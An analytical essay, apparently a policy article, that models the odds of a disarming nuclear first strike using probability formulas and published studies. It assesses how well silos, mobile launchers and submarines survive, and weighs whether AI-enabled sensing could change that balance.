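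Suppose the defender has N launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability d. If the result at one launcher has no bearing on the result at another, the probabilities multiply. The attacker destroys two launchers with probability d × d, three with probability d × d × d, and all of them with probability

P(no survivors) = d^N

Each launcher survives with probability 1 − d, so

expected survivors = N(1 − d)

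If an enemy has 300 launchers with one warhead each and d is 99 per cent, three launchers survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If the attacker has no missile defences and every surviving missile works and reaches a city, a strike expected to destroy 99 per cent of the enemy's force still leaves the attacker with about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one city.

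A leader who would accept some losses needs the chance that at most k launchers survive. That is the sum of the chances of exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k survivors:

P(at most k survive) = Σ C(N, j) × (1 − d)^j × d^(N − j), for j from 0 to k

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j launchers survive. At 99 per cent, the chance that four or fewer survive is about 82 per cent, so a strike that would almost certainly fail by Bundy's standard would probably succeed by a slightly looser one that allowed up to four survivors.

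The formula also gives the d an attacker needs for 90 per cent confidence of staying within a given limit.

| Arrivals the leader would accept | d needed | Launchers the attacker can afford to miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.965% | 1 in 2,850 |
| Up to four | 99.19% | 1 in 123 |
| Up to five | 98.95% | 1 in 95 |
| Up to a hundred | about 70% | 3 in 10 |

For a leader whom five arriving warheads would deter, the right row is "up to four".

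An attacker willing to be hit by five retaliatory weapons instead of none can miss thirty times as often, and few technical advances help the attacker that much. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calculated that two warheads from an American Minuteman missile had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance now. Nearly four decades of better guidance cut misses to about a fifth of what they were.

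An attacker can also raise d by aiming several warheads at each launcher. If each destroys its target with probability s, and the warheads fail independently, then r of them give

d = 1 − (1 − s)^r

Press's 96 per cent chance of destroying a launcher with two warheads implies 80 per cent with one. Against 300 launchers, the attacker would then need 300 warheads (one per launcher) to keep the number of retaliatory warheads that arrive to a hundred or fewer, 900 (three per launcher) to keep it to four or fewer, and 1,500 (five per launcher) to have 90 per cent confidence that none arrive. The United States has about 1,770 warheads on missiles or at operational bases, so the strictest standard would use up most of them on a force smaller than Russia's or China's.

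The 90 per cent figure is only a convention. Against 300 launchers, a leader who will accept no more than a 1 per cent chance of retaliation needs a d of about 99.997 per cent, or one miss in 30,000, while one who will accept a 50 per cent chance needs only 99.77 per cent.

### Adding a defence

Suppose defences intercept a fraction i of the missiles that survive. Each launcher then lands a warhead with probability (1 − d)(1 − i). With an invented interception rate of 90 per cent, the attacker can miss ten times as many launchers and get the same result. The d needed for no arrivals falls from 99.965 to about 99.65 per cent, and for up to five arrivals it falls to about 89.5 per cent.

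A defence that good would let through only about 30 of the 300 missiles even if every launcher survived, so a leader who would accept a hundred arrivals would not need to strike. Even with that defence, a leader who would accept none would need to destroy all but about one launcher in 285.

### Weapons that survive together

Real launchers do not survive independently of one another, because a submarine that escapes the strike still has all its missiles. If it carries 12 missiles with one warhead each, the 90 per cent defence has a 0.9^12, or 28 per cent, chance of stopping them all, so at least one gets through 72 per cent of the time. If an American submarine fired its 80 to 100 warheads, eight to ten would get through on average. A 90 per cent chance of stopping all 80 would require an interception rate of about 99.87 per cent.

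Grouping weapons in this way can also help the attacker. If the 300 warheads are on 25 submarines instead of 300 trucks, and the attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each vessel, three warheads survive on average, as before. But the chance of destroying everything rises from 5 per cent to 78 per cent, because the attacker has to succeed only 25 times. Any failure, however, leaves at least 12 warheads. Submarines protect a deterrent because finding one at sea is far harder than a 99 per cent chance implies, and a navy with few boats depends heavily on that difficulty. To be 90 per cent confident of destroying ten submarines, an attacker needs about a 99 per cent chance against each, but it needs only a 90 per cent chance against Britain's one boat on patrol.

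A common-cause failure is a single error that makes many parts of an attack fail together. The planners may be wrong about where the submarines patrol, or a software fault may affect every missile of one type. If such a failure has probability c, then

P(success) = (1 − c) × P(success if there is no such failure)

With c at 5 per cent, confidence can't exceed 95 per cent however good each weapon is. To be 90 per cent confident of no arrivals, the attacker in the 300-launcher example now needs a d of 99.982 per cent, which means it can miss only half as often as before. Once c reaches 10 per cent, no value of d gives more than 90 per cent confidence. Adding warheads doesn't help either, because they would fail for the same reason as the rest.

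Launch on warning belongs in this category, because it can empty hundreds of silos at once. A 5 per cent chance of that happening has the same effect on the sum as a 5 per cent chance of a software fault.

Relying on AI to find the targets could add another shared weakness. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that deceptive data can make a neural network misidentify objects with high confidence. If one system sorted all the images, a defender who found a disguise that fooled it could use that disguise on every truck. Ten satellites feeding the same system would not provide ten independent judgements. An attacker could reduce the danger by using several differently built systems, although systems trained on the same images might share blind spots.

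### Published models of an attack on Russia

*The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, 2006) contains the best-known published calculation of a modern disarming strike. Lieber and Press used standard unclassified formulas to simulate an American surprise attack on Russia's long-range forces. They assigned the most accurate warheads to the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving ones to the forces that could react soonest. They aimed at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile at every Russian weapon system, to give Russian leaders almost no warning.

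"The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy" found that an American first strike would have a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. The result held if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, or only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. The paper added that an attack would involve many uncertainties and that success was not guaranteed.

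According to James Wirtz, the longer academic version, *The End of MAD?* (2006), modelled 2,890 weapons attacking 799 targets, an average of about 3.6 weapons per target. To be 90 per cent confident of destroying all 799, the attacker would need a chance of destroying each target, d, of about 99.987 per cent.

The test at 70 per cent reliability is hard to reconcile with independent failures. The chance that every weapon assigned to a target fails is 2.7 per cent (0.3^3) with three weapons and 0.8 per cent with four. Even if the weapons were spread as evenly as possible, three or four to a target, about 12 of the 799 targets would receive no working weapon. The claim could still hold if commanders replaced missiles that failed at launch, or if many of the 799 targets were separate points on the same base. It would then depend on those arrangements as well as on accuracy.

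Wirtz, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, objected to the model's assumptions in a letter printed in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). He argued that Lieber and Press had settled the outcome before doing any calculation, by assuming that Russia's submarines were in port, its mobile missiles were in their garrisons, and its radars would not detect the attack in time. An American official who ordered a strike on those assumptions would need "nerves of steel or brains of lead". In another letter, Tom Sauer argued that the calculation hardly mattered because one accurate and invulnerable Russian weapon would be enough to deter a strike.

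Lieber and Press replied that neither man had challenged their finding that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. But Wirtz had rejected the inputs behind it. Lieber and Press had evidence for some of those inputs. They wrote that Russian submarines had made only about two patrols a year since 2000, so on most days all nine boats were in port. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), published on a website about Russian nuclear forces, disputed their evidence on patrols, bombers and missile tests. The assumption that the submarines would be in port was still reasonable for 2006, since an attacker can choose when to strike. The rest of the plan depends on the assumption that Russia would neither notice American preparations nor launch in time, which is much harder to test.

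The estimates change greatly with assumptions about where the weapons would be. Rodriguez (2019), in *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*, estimated that between 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American attack, and between 990 and 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian one. She judged that neither country could yet reliably find hidden submarines, aircraft or mobile launchers. Even her lowest figure is more than four times the hundred-warhead threshold, though some of the surviving warheads would never reach their targets.

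Rodriguez also cites a 2001 Natural Resources Defense Council study that shows why the last few targets are so hard to destroy. A modelled attack with 720 warheads, two for each of Russia's 360 silos at the time, severely damaged all but 24. Another 360 warheads damaged only seven more. If the silos had all been alike, the first result would imply that each warhead succeeded about 74 per cent of the time, and a third warhead on each silo would have left about six. The model left 17, probably because most of the survivors were the hardest silos. By the study's figures, a 335-kiloton warhead had a 66 per cent chance of success against a silo built around 1966 but only 39 per cent against one from around 1975. Using an average d can therefore make the last silos look easier to destroy than they are.

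In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press said they had chosen Russia as the hardest case for their argument about accuracy. They also conceded that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation. China has since done much of this.

### Published models of an attack on China

Wu Riqiang had earlier described China as relying on the attacker's uncertainty, which he argued in *Certainty of Uncertainty* deters only if it is high enough. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), he tried to measure that uncertainty with a simplified model of attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in all three cases and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low.

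Wu's results are good evidence that China accepted a vulnerable force for decades, but weaker evidence that its leaders thought the force was enough to deter an attack. China may have lacked the money or technology for a better force. It expanded its force rapidly once it had both, which fits that explanation.

The most recent calculation, in *Is the Hunt Back On?*, applies a version of Wu's model to China's 2025 force and a hypothetical 2035 force. The paper, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, appeared after Israel destroyed many of Iran's missile launchers in June 2025. In the model, China moves its mobile missiles to underground sites in a crisis, and American sensors have several chances to detect them on the way.

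| Chinese force | Expected to survive an American strike |
|---|---|
| Silos, 2025 | none |
| Silos, 2035, all loaded | at most two or three missiles |
| Mobile launchers at peacetime readiness | very few |
| Mobile launchers on high alert, 2030s | at most 22, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

The result for silos depends mainly on the accuracy of American warheads and the assumption that China does not launch on warning. CSIS notes that a mature launch-on-warning posture would change this result. For mobile missiles, the main inputs are China's alert level and the chance of detecting each launcher, which CSIS took from Wu's study.

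The number of weapons "expected to survive" is an average, but a leader needs to know the odds. If the misses are independent, an average of two or three surviving silos means only a 5 to 14 per cent chance that none survives. If Chinese forces were on high alert, close to 30 warheads would be expected to survive, which is far too many for a leader who would accept none or four, but not for one who would accept a hundred. The hypothetical 90 per cent defence would stop all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time, but would let four or fewer through about 82 per cent of the time. The same calculation could therefore support either attacking or not, depending on how many warheads the leader would accept.

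CSIS nevertheless thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this advantage. It assumes that the country would have to keep half its deployed weapons in reserve against Russia, and finds that the attack on China would then use too many warheads. Conventional missiles could hit some of the targets, but they lack the range to reach silo fields deep inside China and might already be scarce in a war.

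Having many launchers helps China even if each one is easy to destroy. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 20 of China's old silo-based missiles, the minimum Lieber and Press took, an attacker would need about a 99.74 per cent chance of destroying each one. With the same chance against each of the 475 ICBM launchers in the Nuclear Notebook, the attacker would have only a 30 per cent chance of destroying them all, and would need at least 24 times as many warheads.

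### A strike that nobody can rehearse

All these calculations treat d as known. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) is the most careful public study of how well an attacker could know it. Bunn and Tsipis examined a Soviet attack on America's 1,000 Minuteman silos with two half-megaton warheads aimed at each. If every warhead worked, the attack would destroy 86 per cent of the silos. With a more plausible reliability of 75 per cent, it would destroy 72 per cent. They then varied the other inputs by amounts they considered conservative.

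| Change from the planner's estimate | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Accuracy 10% worse | 66% |
| Reliability 10% lower | 67% |
| Effective explosive power 25% lower | 66% |
| Silos 20% harder | 68% |
| First explosions disrupt some later warheads | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

No single change makes much difference, but together they nearly double the number of surviving silos, from 280 to 550. Lieber and Press reported varying their inputs one at a time, which shows little about how a strike would fare if several things went wrong at once. Bunn and Tsipis also expected the problem to shrink, and they have been largely right. They calculated that a missile twice as accurate would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos even under unfavourable conditions, because small errors matter less when a weapon is more accurate than it needs to be.

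Greater accuracy does not remove errors that affect many warheads at once. Bunn and Tsipis point out that if the attacker's map puts one silo 20 metres too far south, it probably misplaces the neighbouring silos too. Unexpected winds would push every warhead falling on the same field in the same direction. Errors average out over two thousand warheads when they are independent, but not when the whole force shares them.

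Flight tests cannot show whether missiles are reliable enough for a disarming strike. Bunn and Tsipis reported that a new American ICBM typically had 25 to 30 flight tests, followed by five to ten a year. Thirty flawless tests would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the missile fails less than about one time in ten. Demonstrating a success rate of 99.965 per cent with the same confidence would take about 8,500 successes in a row. Aiming several warheads at each target lowers the reliability each one needs, but only if their failures are independent, and testing missiles one at a time cannot show that they are.

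The tests also differed from a real attack. American missiles flew to Kwajalein lagoon in the Pacific, which has some of the calmest air in the world, and most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres instead of the about 10,000 of a wartime flight. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. Computers now simulate much of this far better than they could in 1983, but an attacker would still rely on a simulation it could not check against a real attack.

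Even a small doubt about d matters to a leader who would accept no arrivals. Suppose planners are 90 per cent sure that d is 99.965 per cent but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is only 99 per cent. Their confidence of destroying all 300 launchers drops from 90 per cent to about 81 per cent. A leader who would accept a hundred arrivals has much more room for error. If d turned out to be 75 per cent instead of the expected 80 per cent, that leader's strike would still almost certainly stay within the limit.

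The defender has some of the missing information. An attacker can practise tracking the submarines it knows about, but not those it has never detected. Every formula above also assumes that the attacker knows N. A launcher missing from the target list has a d of zero, so a strike can destroy everything on the list and still bring retaliation. Outsiders know even less. In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) noted that secrecy had forced Lieber and Press to use Cold War data on Soviet submarines in a later study, which left the vulnerability of modern boats uncertain. An attacker would have better data on its own sensors, but not on every countermeasure the defender was saving for a war.

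The defender can also change d at short notice. Wirtz observed that moving a few mobile missiles out of garrison, or sending some submarines to sea, could greatly increase the number of survivors. He thought this protected both sides, since a leader has little reason to attack outside a crisis, and in a crisis the defender's forces would be on alert. That reasoning is persuasive for a war that grows out of a crisis, but weaker for a preventive war, which a leader could start before the rival has any reason to disperse its forces.

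## Finding and destroying silos, mobile launchers and submarines

The calculations so far treated all launchers alike, but launchers survive for different reasons. An attacker knows where silos are but has to hit them hard enough to destroy them. Mobile launchers and submarines are far easier to destroy, but the attacker has to know where they are when the weapon arrives. AI could help more with finding targets than with hitting them, so the current debate is mostly about mobile launchers and submarines.

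### Silos

Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends on how close it lands, how much blast the silo can withstand and whether the missile works at all. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If R is the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo, a working warhead succeeds with probability

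P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

A warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo when its lethal radius (R) equals its circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of such warheads land. Halving the CEP raises the chance to 94 per cent, but doubling the yield raises it only to 67 per cent, because R grows with the cube root of the yield. Matching the effect of halving the CEP would take eight times the yield.

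Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better guidance has removed much of the protection that hardened silos once gave. Submarine missiles have improved even more than the Minuteman. Public estimates put the CEP of the Trident II at roughly a quarter of that of the Trident I, the 1980s missile it replaced. By the formula, an improvement of that size raises a 10 per cent chance of destroying a silo to just over 80 per cent.

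Lieber and Press add two less obvious gains for the attacker. In the 1980s, a warhead that narrowly missed a silo could throw up debris that wrecked the next warhead, which limited how many an attacker could usefully aim at one silo. An accurate warhead usually either hits or fails to explode, and one that fails to explode throws up no debris. Commanders can also learn soon after launch that a missile has failed and send a replacement.

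Few critics have disputed that American warheads are now this accurate. Critics have instead asked whether the silos would still contain missiles when the warheads landed, and whether similar optimism about mobile launchers and submarines is justified. Better guidance also cannot prevent malfunctions, which may account for most of the remaining failures. Press's figure of 96 per cent for two Minuteman warheads is what an attacker would get if each warhead malfunctioned one time in five and otherwise never missed.

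At that rate, aiming three warheads at each of Russia's 126 loaded silos would leave one silo intact on average, with a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. Aiming five at each would raise that chance to 96 per cent but take 630 warheads. A single surviving SS-18 can carry ten warheads, so a leader willing to accept four warheads landing has almost as little room for error as one who would accept none. The United States would need 1,715 of the 1,770 warheads it has on missiles or at bases to aim five at each of China's 343 silos. China, with a total of about 620 warheads, could not aim even two at each of America's 450 silos.

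AI might matter more by reducing the number of people an attack kills. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects better guidance to let an attacker use very small warheads and keep deaths in the tens of thousands. His essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a 1986 study which estimated that fallout from an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale writes that a 0.3-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 10 to 15 metres would be enough to destroy a silo.

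No ICBM is known to be that accurate, and such a small warhead leaves very little room for error. The 20-metre mapping mistake that Bunn and Tsipis described would hardly matter for a half-megaton warhead, but it could cause all the small warheads aimed at a missile field to fail. Fewer civilian deaths would weaken one of the objections that restrained Truman but would not reduce retaliation.

A country with missile silos can build more of them, conceal which ones are loaded, or launch on warning. Lieber and Press conclude that the growing vulnerability of arsenals should make governments wary of arms cuts, since treaties reduce the number of targets while engineers improve the weapons aimed at them. For example, an attacker with a 99.2 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 9 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers in an arsenal of 300, but a 30 per cent chance in an arsenal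 of 150.

### Trucks in their garrisons

A mobile launcher in its garrison is an unhardened target at a known location. Russia groups its launchers in regiments of nine, so its 198 launchers make 22 regiments. If each regiment were in a single garrison, and an attacker aimed three warheads at each garrison, with a 20 per cent failure rate per warhead, the attacker would have an 84 per cent chance of destroying all 22. But a single regiment out on exercise could still have up to 36 warheads, four on each missile.

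Pimpale thinks an attacker who strikes without warning could largely ignore the problem of tracking truck-mounted launchers. But he expects a state that lost confidence in its submarines to start keeping its trucks on the road in peacetime. Success in finding submarines could therefore make the trucks harder to destroy.

### Trucks on the move

Once launchers disperse, the attacker's problem is mainly one of time. The revisit time is the interval between one look at a place and the next. A truck that drives at speed v for a time t after its last sighting can be anywhere within a distance vt, so in open country the search area is

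A = π(vt)²

A mobile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 35 square kilometres after a five-minute gap in surveillance, and within 1,257 after half an hour. It can also keep moving while the attacker's warhead is in flight. Even if the attacker saw the launcher at the moment the warhead was fired, a ten-minute flight would leave a search area of 140 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, because a heavy launcher cannot drive everywhere.

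An attacker with enough warheads can bombard the whole area where a mobile launcher could be. Suppose, for illustration, that one warhead destroys any launcher in an area of 30 square kilometres. The attacker would then need two warheads for a launcher it saw five minutes ago and 42 for one it saw half an hour ago. Using 42 warheads on each of China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers would take more than 5,500, about three times as many as the United States has on missiles or at bases.

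Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, and Pimpale reports that one currently passes over a given region about every 30 minutes. The United States plans to begin launching a constellation in 2028 that would monitor moving vehicles continuously. According to a research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation (2021), one radar mode detects vehicles only while they are moving, and another can image a parked vehicle but has a narrow field of view. A wide search can therefore lose a vehicle when it stops.

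The most thorough public modelling of this problem is Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites, simulated how often they would detect launchers, and modelled how an attacker would spread its warheads over the areas where launchers might be. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found the system vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that it was unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously.

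The United States could afford a few hundred billion dollars over a decade, and launching satellites has become cheaper. MacDonald's argument about countermeasures is stronger than the one about cost, because countermeasures cost the defender so little. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald criticised other researchers for implicitly assuming that crews would operate their launchers badly. Crews who know when satellites pass overhead can shelter during each pass and move between passes, though this gets harder as the gaps shrink.

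In an earlier, more cautious Chinese study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li thought that China's DF-31 launchers might not survive a nuclear attack because the American arsenal was so large. But Li doubted that a proposed American radar system could track them persistently if China took simple countermeasures. The American stockpile has since shrunk and China now has many more launchers, so bombarding large areas has become less practical.

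### What AI can and cannot see

AI's clearest contribution is sorting images. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can examine. The country also has plenty of pictures of Chinese launchers for training an AI system, because China shows them in parades in Beijing. He thought AI might reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard by orders of magnitude.

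Even a very accurate detection system can miss launchers and mistake other vehicles for them. If 100 launchers were among a million other large vehicles, a system that recognised 99 per cent of launchers and mislabelled one other vehicle in 10,000 would, on average, find 99 launchers, miss one and flag 100 other vehicles. If its errors were independent, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of finding all 100 launchers. Repeated searches would help, unless the missed launcher was under a roof each time.

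Decoys make the attacker's task harder. If China built nine convincing decoys for each of its 132 launchers, an attacker that could not tell them apart would face 1,320 targets, each needing at least one warhead. The defender would have to pay for crews as well as vehicles, because an attacker would soon recognize a decoy that never moved like a launcher.

Pimpale accepts that the defender's best measures are simple and would take only weeks or months. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and cloth over the mesh blocks cameras. He suggests that an attacker could then detect exhaust gases with satellite-mounted lasers, and the defender could answer with sealed tunnels or electric vehicles. He argues that by then the cheap mobile force has become an expensive fixed one, much like the shelters the United States planned for its MX missile around 1980.

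The comparison favours the defender more than Pimpale acknowledges. The MX plan would have hidden 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, and an attacker would have had to hit every shelter. No country now has 4,600 warheads ready to use. Such a network would be expensive for China or Russia, but it would defeat a disarming strike by today's arsenals.

Attacks on mobile missile launchers in past wars have had mixed results. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft carried out roughly 1,500 strikes against targets linked to Iraq's Scud missiles, but the US Air Force's official survey found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Israel did far better against Iran in June 2025, but it had control of the air, and Iran still fired more than 500 missiles in 12 days despite losing many of its launchers. A disarming strike has to stop nearly all of the enemy's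 launchers within minutes or hours.

*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, found that the United States, China and Russia were nevertheless all sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles. It warned of an arms race, because building more missiles is one way to offset better tracking. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) examines how the US Army's and Marine Corps' own mobile missile launchers might survive a Chinese search.

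### Why submarines are hard to find

In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew having heard the other. Submariners normally listen with passive sonar, which makes no sound. Active sonar can find a silent boat by sending out a pulse and picking up the echo. But the boat's crew can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo.

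*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why more data does not automatically make submarines easier to find. Searching a large ocean area requires thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a faint signal is a submarine or noise. A sensitive detector produces too many false alarms, but making it less sensitive causes it to miss submarines. False alarms also create false tracks, which the searcher cannot tell from real ones. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, writes that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power.

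The target is also moving, so it can slip into water that the searcher has already checked. If T is the time a searcher needs to sweep the whole area once, the standard formula for a random search gives

P(found by time t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

A search long enough to cover the whole area once has a 63 per cent chance of finding a given submarine. A 95 per cent chance takes three times as long, and the 99 per cent chance that an attacker would need against each of ten submarines takes 4.6 times as long. The attacker also has to keep track of the submarines it has already found while it looks for the rest.

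Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so a submarine following another has to manoeuvre to work out where the other boat is. Stefanick argues that following works only if the follower is quieter than its target or can go faster without giving itself away.

### When the United States could follow Soviet submarines

For part of the Cold War, the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines. The early ones were noisy, and their missiles had short ranges, so boats from the Soviet Union's northern ports had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities. The Navy had laid lines of underwater microphones in those waters. The microphones gave a boat's rough position, which aircraft and submarines then narrowed down. When longer-range missiles let the Soviet boats stay near home, the Navy towed microphones behind ships and tapped Soviet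 undersea cables.

Admiral David Jeremiah commanded the US Pacific Fleet late in the Cold War. In a later interview, which Stefanick quotes, he said of the Soviet submarines, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." He felt able to do "something quite serious" to them at very short notice.

The American political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green studied this record. Winter-Levy, summarising their work for 80,000 Hours, said they found periods between the 1960s and the 1980s when the Soviet Union adapted slowly and the US Navy tracked its submarines better than most writers acknowledge. He added that this advantage never made a successful disarming strike possible. Long and Green also think the United States did better against Soviet mobile missiles than most analysts believe.

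The history of Soviet submarines suggests that a defender won't always respond in time. The Soviet Union learned how exposed its submarines were partly from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold secrets from the late 1960s until 1985, and it then built quieter ones. Without a spy, it might have taken longer to notice. A country's second-strike force can become much less safe without any visible sign, because the side tracking it has every reason to keep its success secret.

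The advantage has since shrunk. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress that Chinese missile submarines were "not so loud" that the Navy could be sure of finding them in a crisis. Russia's newer submarines are even quieter. According to Stefanick, the United States had 96 nuclear attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. It would need at least 19 attack submarines to follow all 13 Russian and six Chinese missile submarines, at a time when they would also be needed elsewhere for a war over Taiwan.

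Russia and China also protect their submarines by keeping them in defended waters near home, called bastions. An American submarine searching a bastion risks being detected by the defender's sensors. If those sensors find the intruder three times as quickly as the intruder finds its target, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of detecting the other side first. A submarine that hasn't noticed a follower can still lead it past friendly sensors, a practice known as delousing.

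### Satellites, drones and other new ways to search

Several methods of detecting submarines do not depend on sound, but public evidence does not show that any of them works reliably against a slow, deep submarine in the open ocean.

Satellite radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake at the surface. Stefanick accepts this but found no evidence that radar can reliably search for missile submarines, which move slowly and deep. Pimpale considers satellites that shine lasers into the water more promising. He says they could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and an attacker could wait for a clear day.

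Waiting for clear sky might work against one or two submarines but not against the American fleet. Cloud covers roughly 70 per cent of the ocean. If ten submarines were far enough apart for their weather to be unrelated, the chance of clear sky over all ten at once would be about one in 170,000. The attacker could avoid this by finding each submarine on a different day and following it afterwards, which would probably require underwater drones.

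Magnetic sensors detect the distortion that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Pimpale cites a Chinese device from 2017 that could reportedly detect a submarine from six kilometres away. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range means detecting a signal one-eighth as strong. Covering 20 million square kilometres of ocean simultaneously would take about 177,000 sensors with a six-kilometre range, even with no overlap. Pimpale also suggests detecting neutrinos, particles from the submarine's reactor that pass through almost everything, but admits that nobody knows whether the compact detector this would require is physically possible.

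Drones are cheaper than submarines and a navy can build them faster. But a drone following a missile submarine would have to match its speed, stay quiet and keep going for weeks or months. Stefanick thinks drones are unlikely to manage this in the next decade or two. Groups of drones could share the work, but they would have to communicate, which could reveal their position. Pimpale expects AI to solve the problem of autonomy and suggests small nuclear power sources for endurance.

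China is working on drones and on a network of ocean sensors called Transparent Oceans. Horowitz (2026) discussed both in testimony to a US congressional commission, but called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public. He still described the stealth and striking power of American attack submarines as unmatched. Asia Times reports a claim in Chinese articles that such a system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, replied that this would require many layers of connected sensors and a lot of data on each submarine's signature.

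Even if the Chinese figure were right, a disarming strike would not be safe. If ten American boats were at sea and each had a 5 per cent chance of surviving, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived.

Forecasts of when the oceans might become transparent differ widely. According to Asia Times, the British engineer David Stupples thinks it could happen in the mid-2030s. The Australian study *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues) described it as likely by the 2050s and suggested that hiding submarines from the new sensors might prove impossible. Sanchez (2026) considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, he examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually.

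Stefanick calls American missile submarines at sea "essentially invulnerable" and expects them to remain so for at least 20 years. He thinks Chinese and Russian submarines will become easier to protect, though their safety depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States sends after them. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled how sound travels in warming seas and found that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it studied.

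Sanchez and Stefanick have the better evidence on methods that engineers already understand. The Australian study's most useful point is that a submarine stays in service for decades, long enough for someone to invent a method that nobody has considered. That possibility deserves more weight if AI does much of the inventing.

### Can the attacker stay ahead?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reject Pimpale's conclusion but accept that AI could improve tracking and that temporary windows of vulnerability might open. Pimpale, in turn, accepts that no single sensor would be decisive and that defenders have good countermeasures. They disagree about whether an attacker with better AI can finish its system, and keep improving it, faster than the defender can respond.

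In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins an arms race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the side building interceptors would win. Pimpale expects a similar fall in the cost of satellites and drones by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost of aerospace hardware is white-collar work that AI could do.

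Pimpale's evidence suggests that a tenfold saving would be difficult. At the two launch companies he examined, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research took 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, 31 to 51 per cent of the spending would remain. To reach a tenfold saving, production would also have to become 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale argues that it could, since production costs include engineers' salaries and overpriced parts. His example is a star tracker, which helps determine which way a satellite is pointing. It can sell for over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

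Cheaper radar satellites would do little to overcome mesh hung over roads, which is cheaper still and works equally well whatever the radar costs. Cheaper sensors would help the attacker more at sea, where the main difficulty is covering an enormous area, but the defender can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy.

Pimpale's better argument is about speed. He thinks a country with a large enough lead could take two to four years to build the sensors to find submarines, while a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with AI designing it. On land, he estimates that the defender can respond in weeks or months. On his timetable, then, the attacker has an opening mainly at sea, and only if new patrol routes, decoys, jamming and escorts cannot protect the old submarines until better ones arrive.

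The attacker would also need to stay ahead throughout. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, much shorter than his construction schedule, but he expects the lead to grow as AI speeds up its own development. AI is advancing faster than his scenario assumed. He expected systems to complete multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, but in November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that public models already succeed half the time on software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That could bring the design work forward by years, but it would do less to speed up factories, rocket launches and trials at sea.

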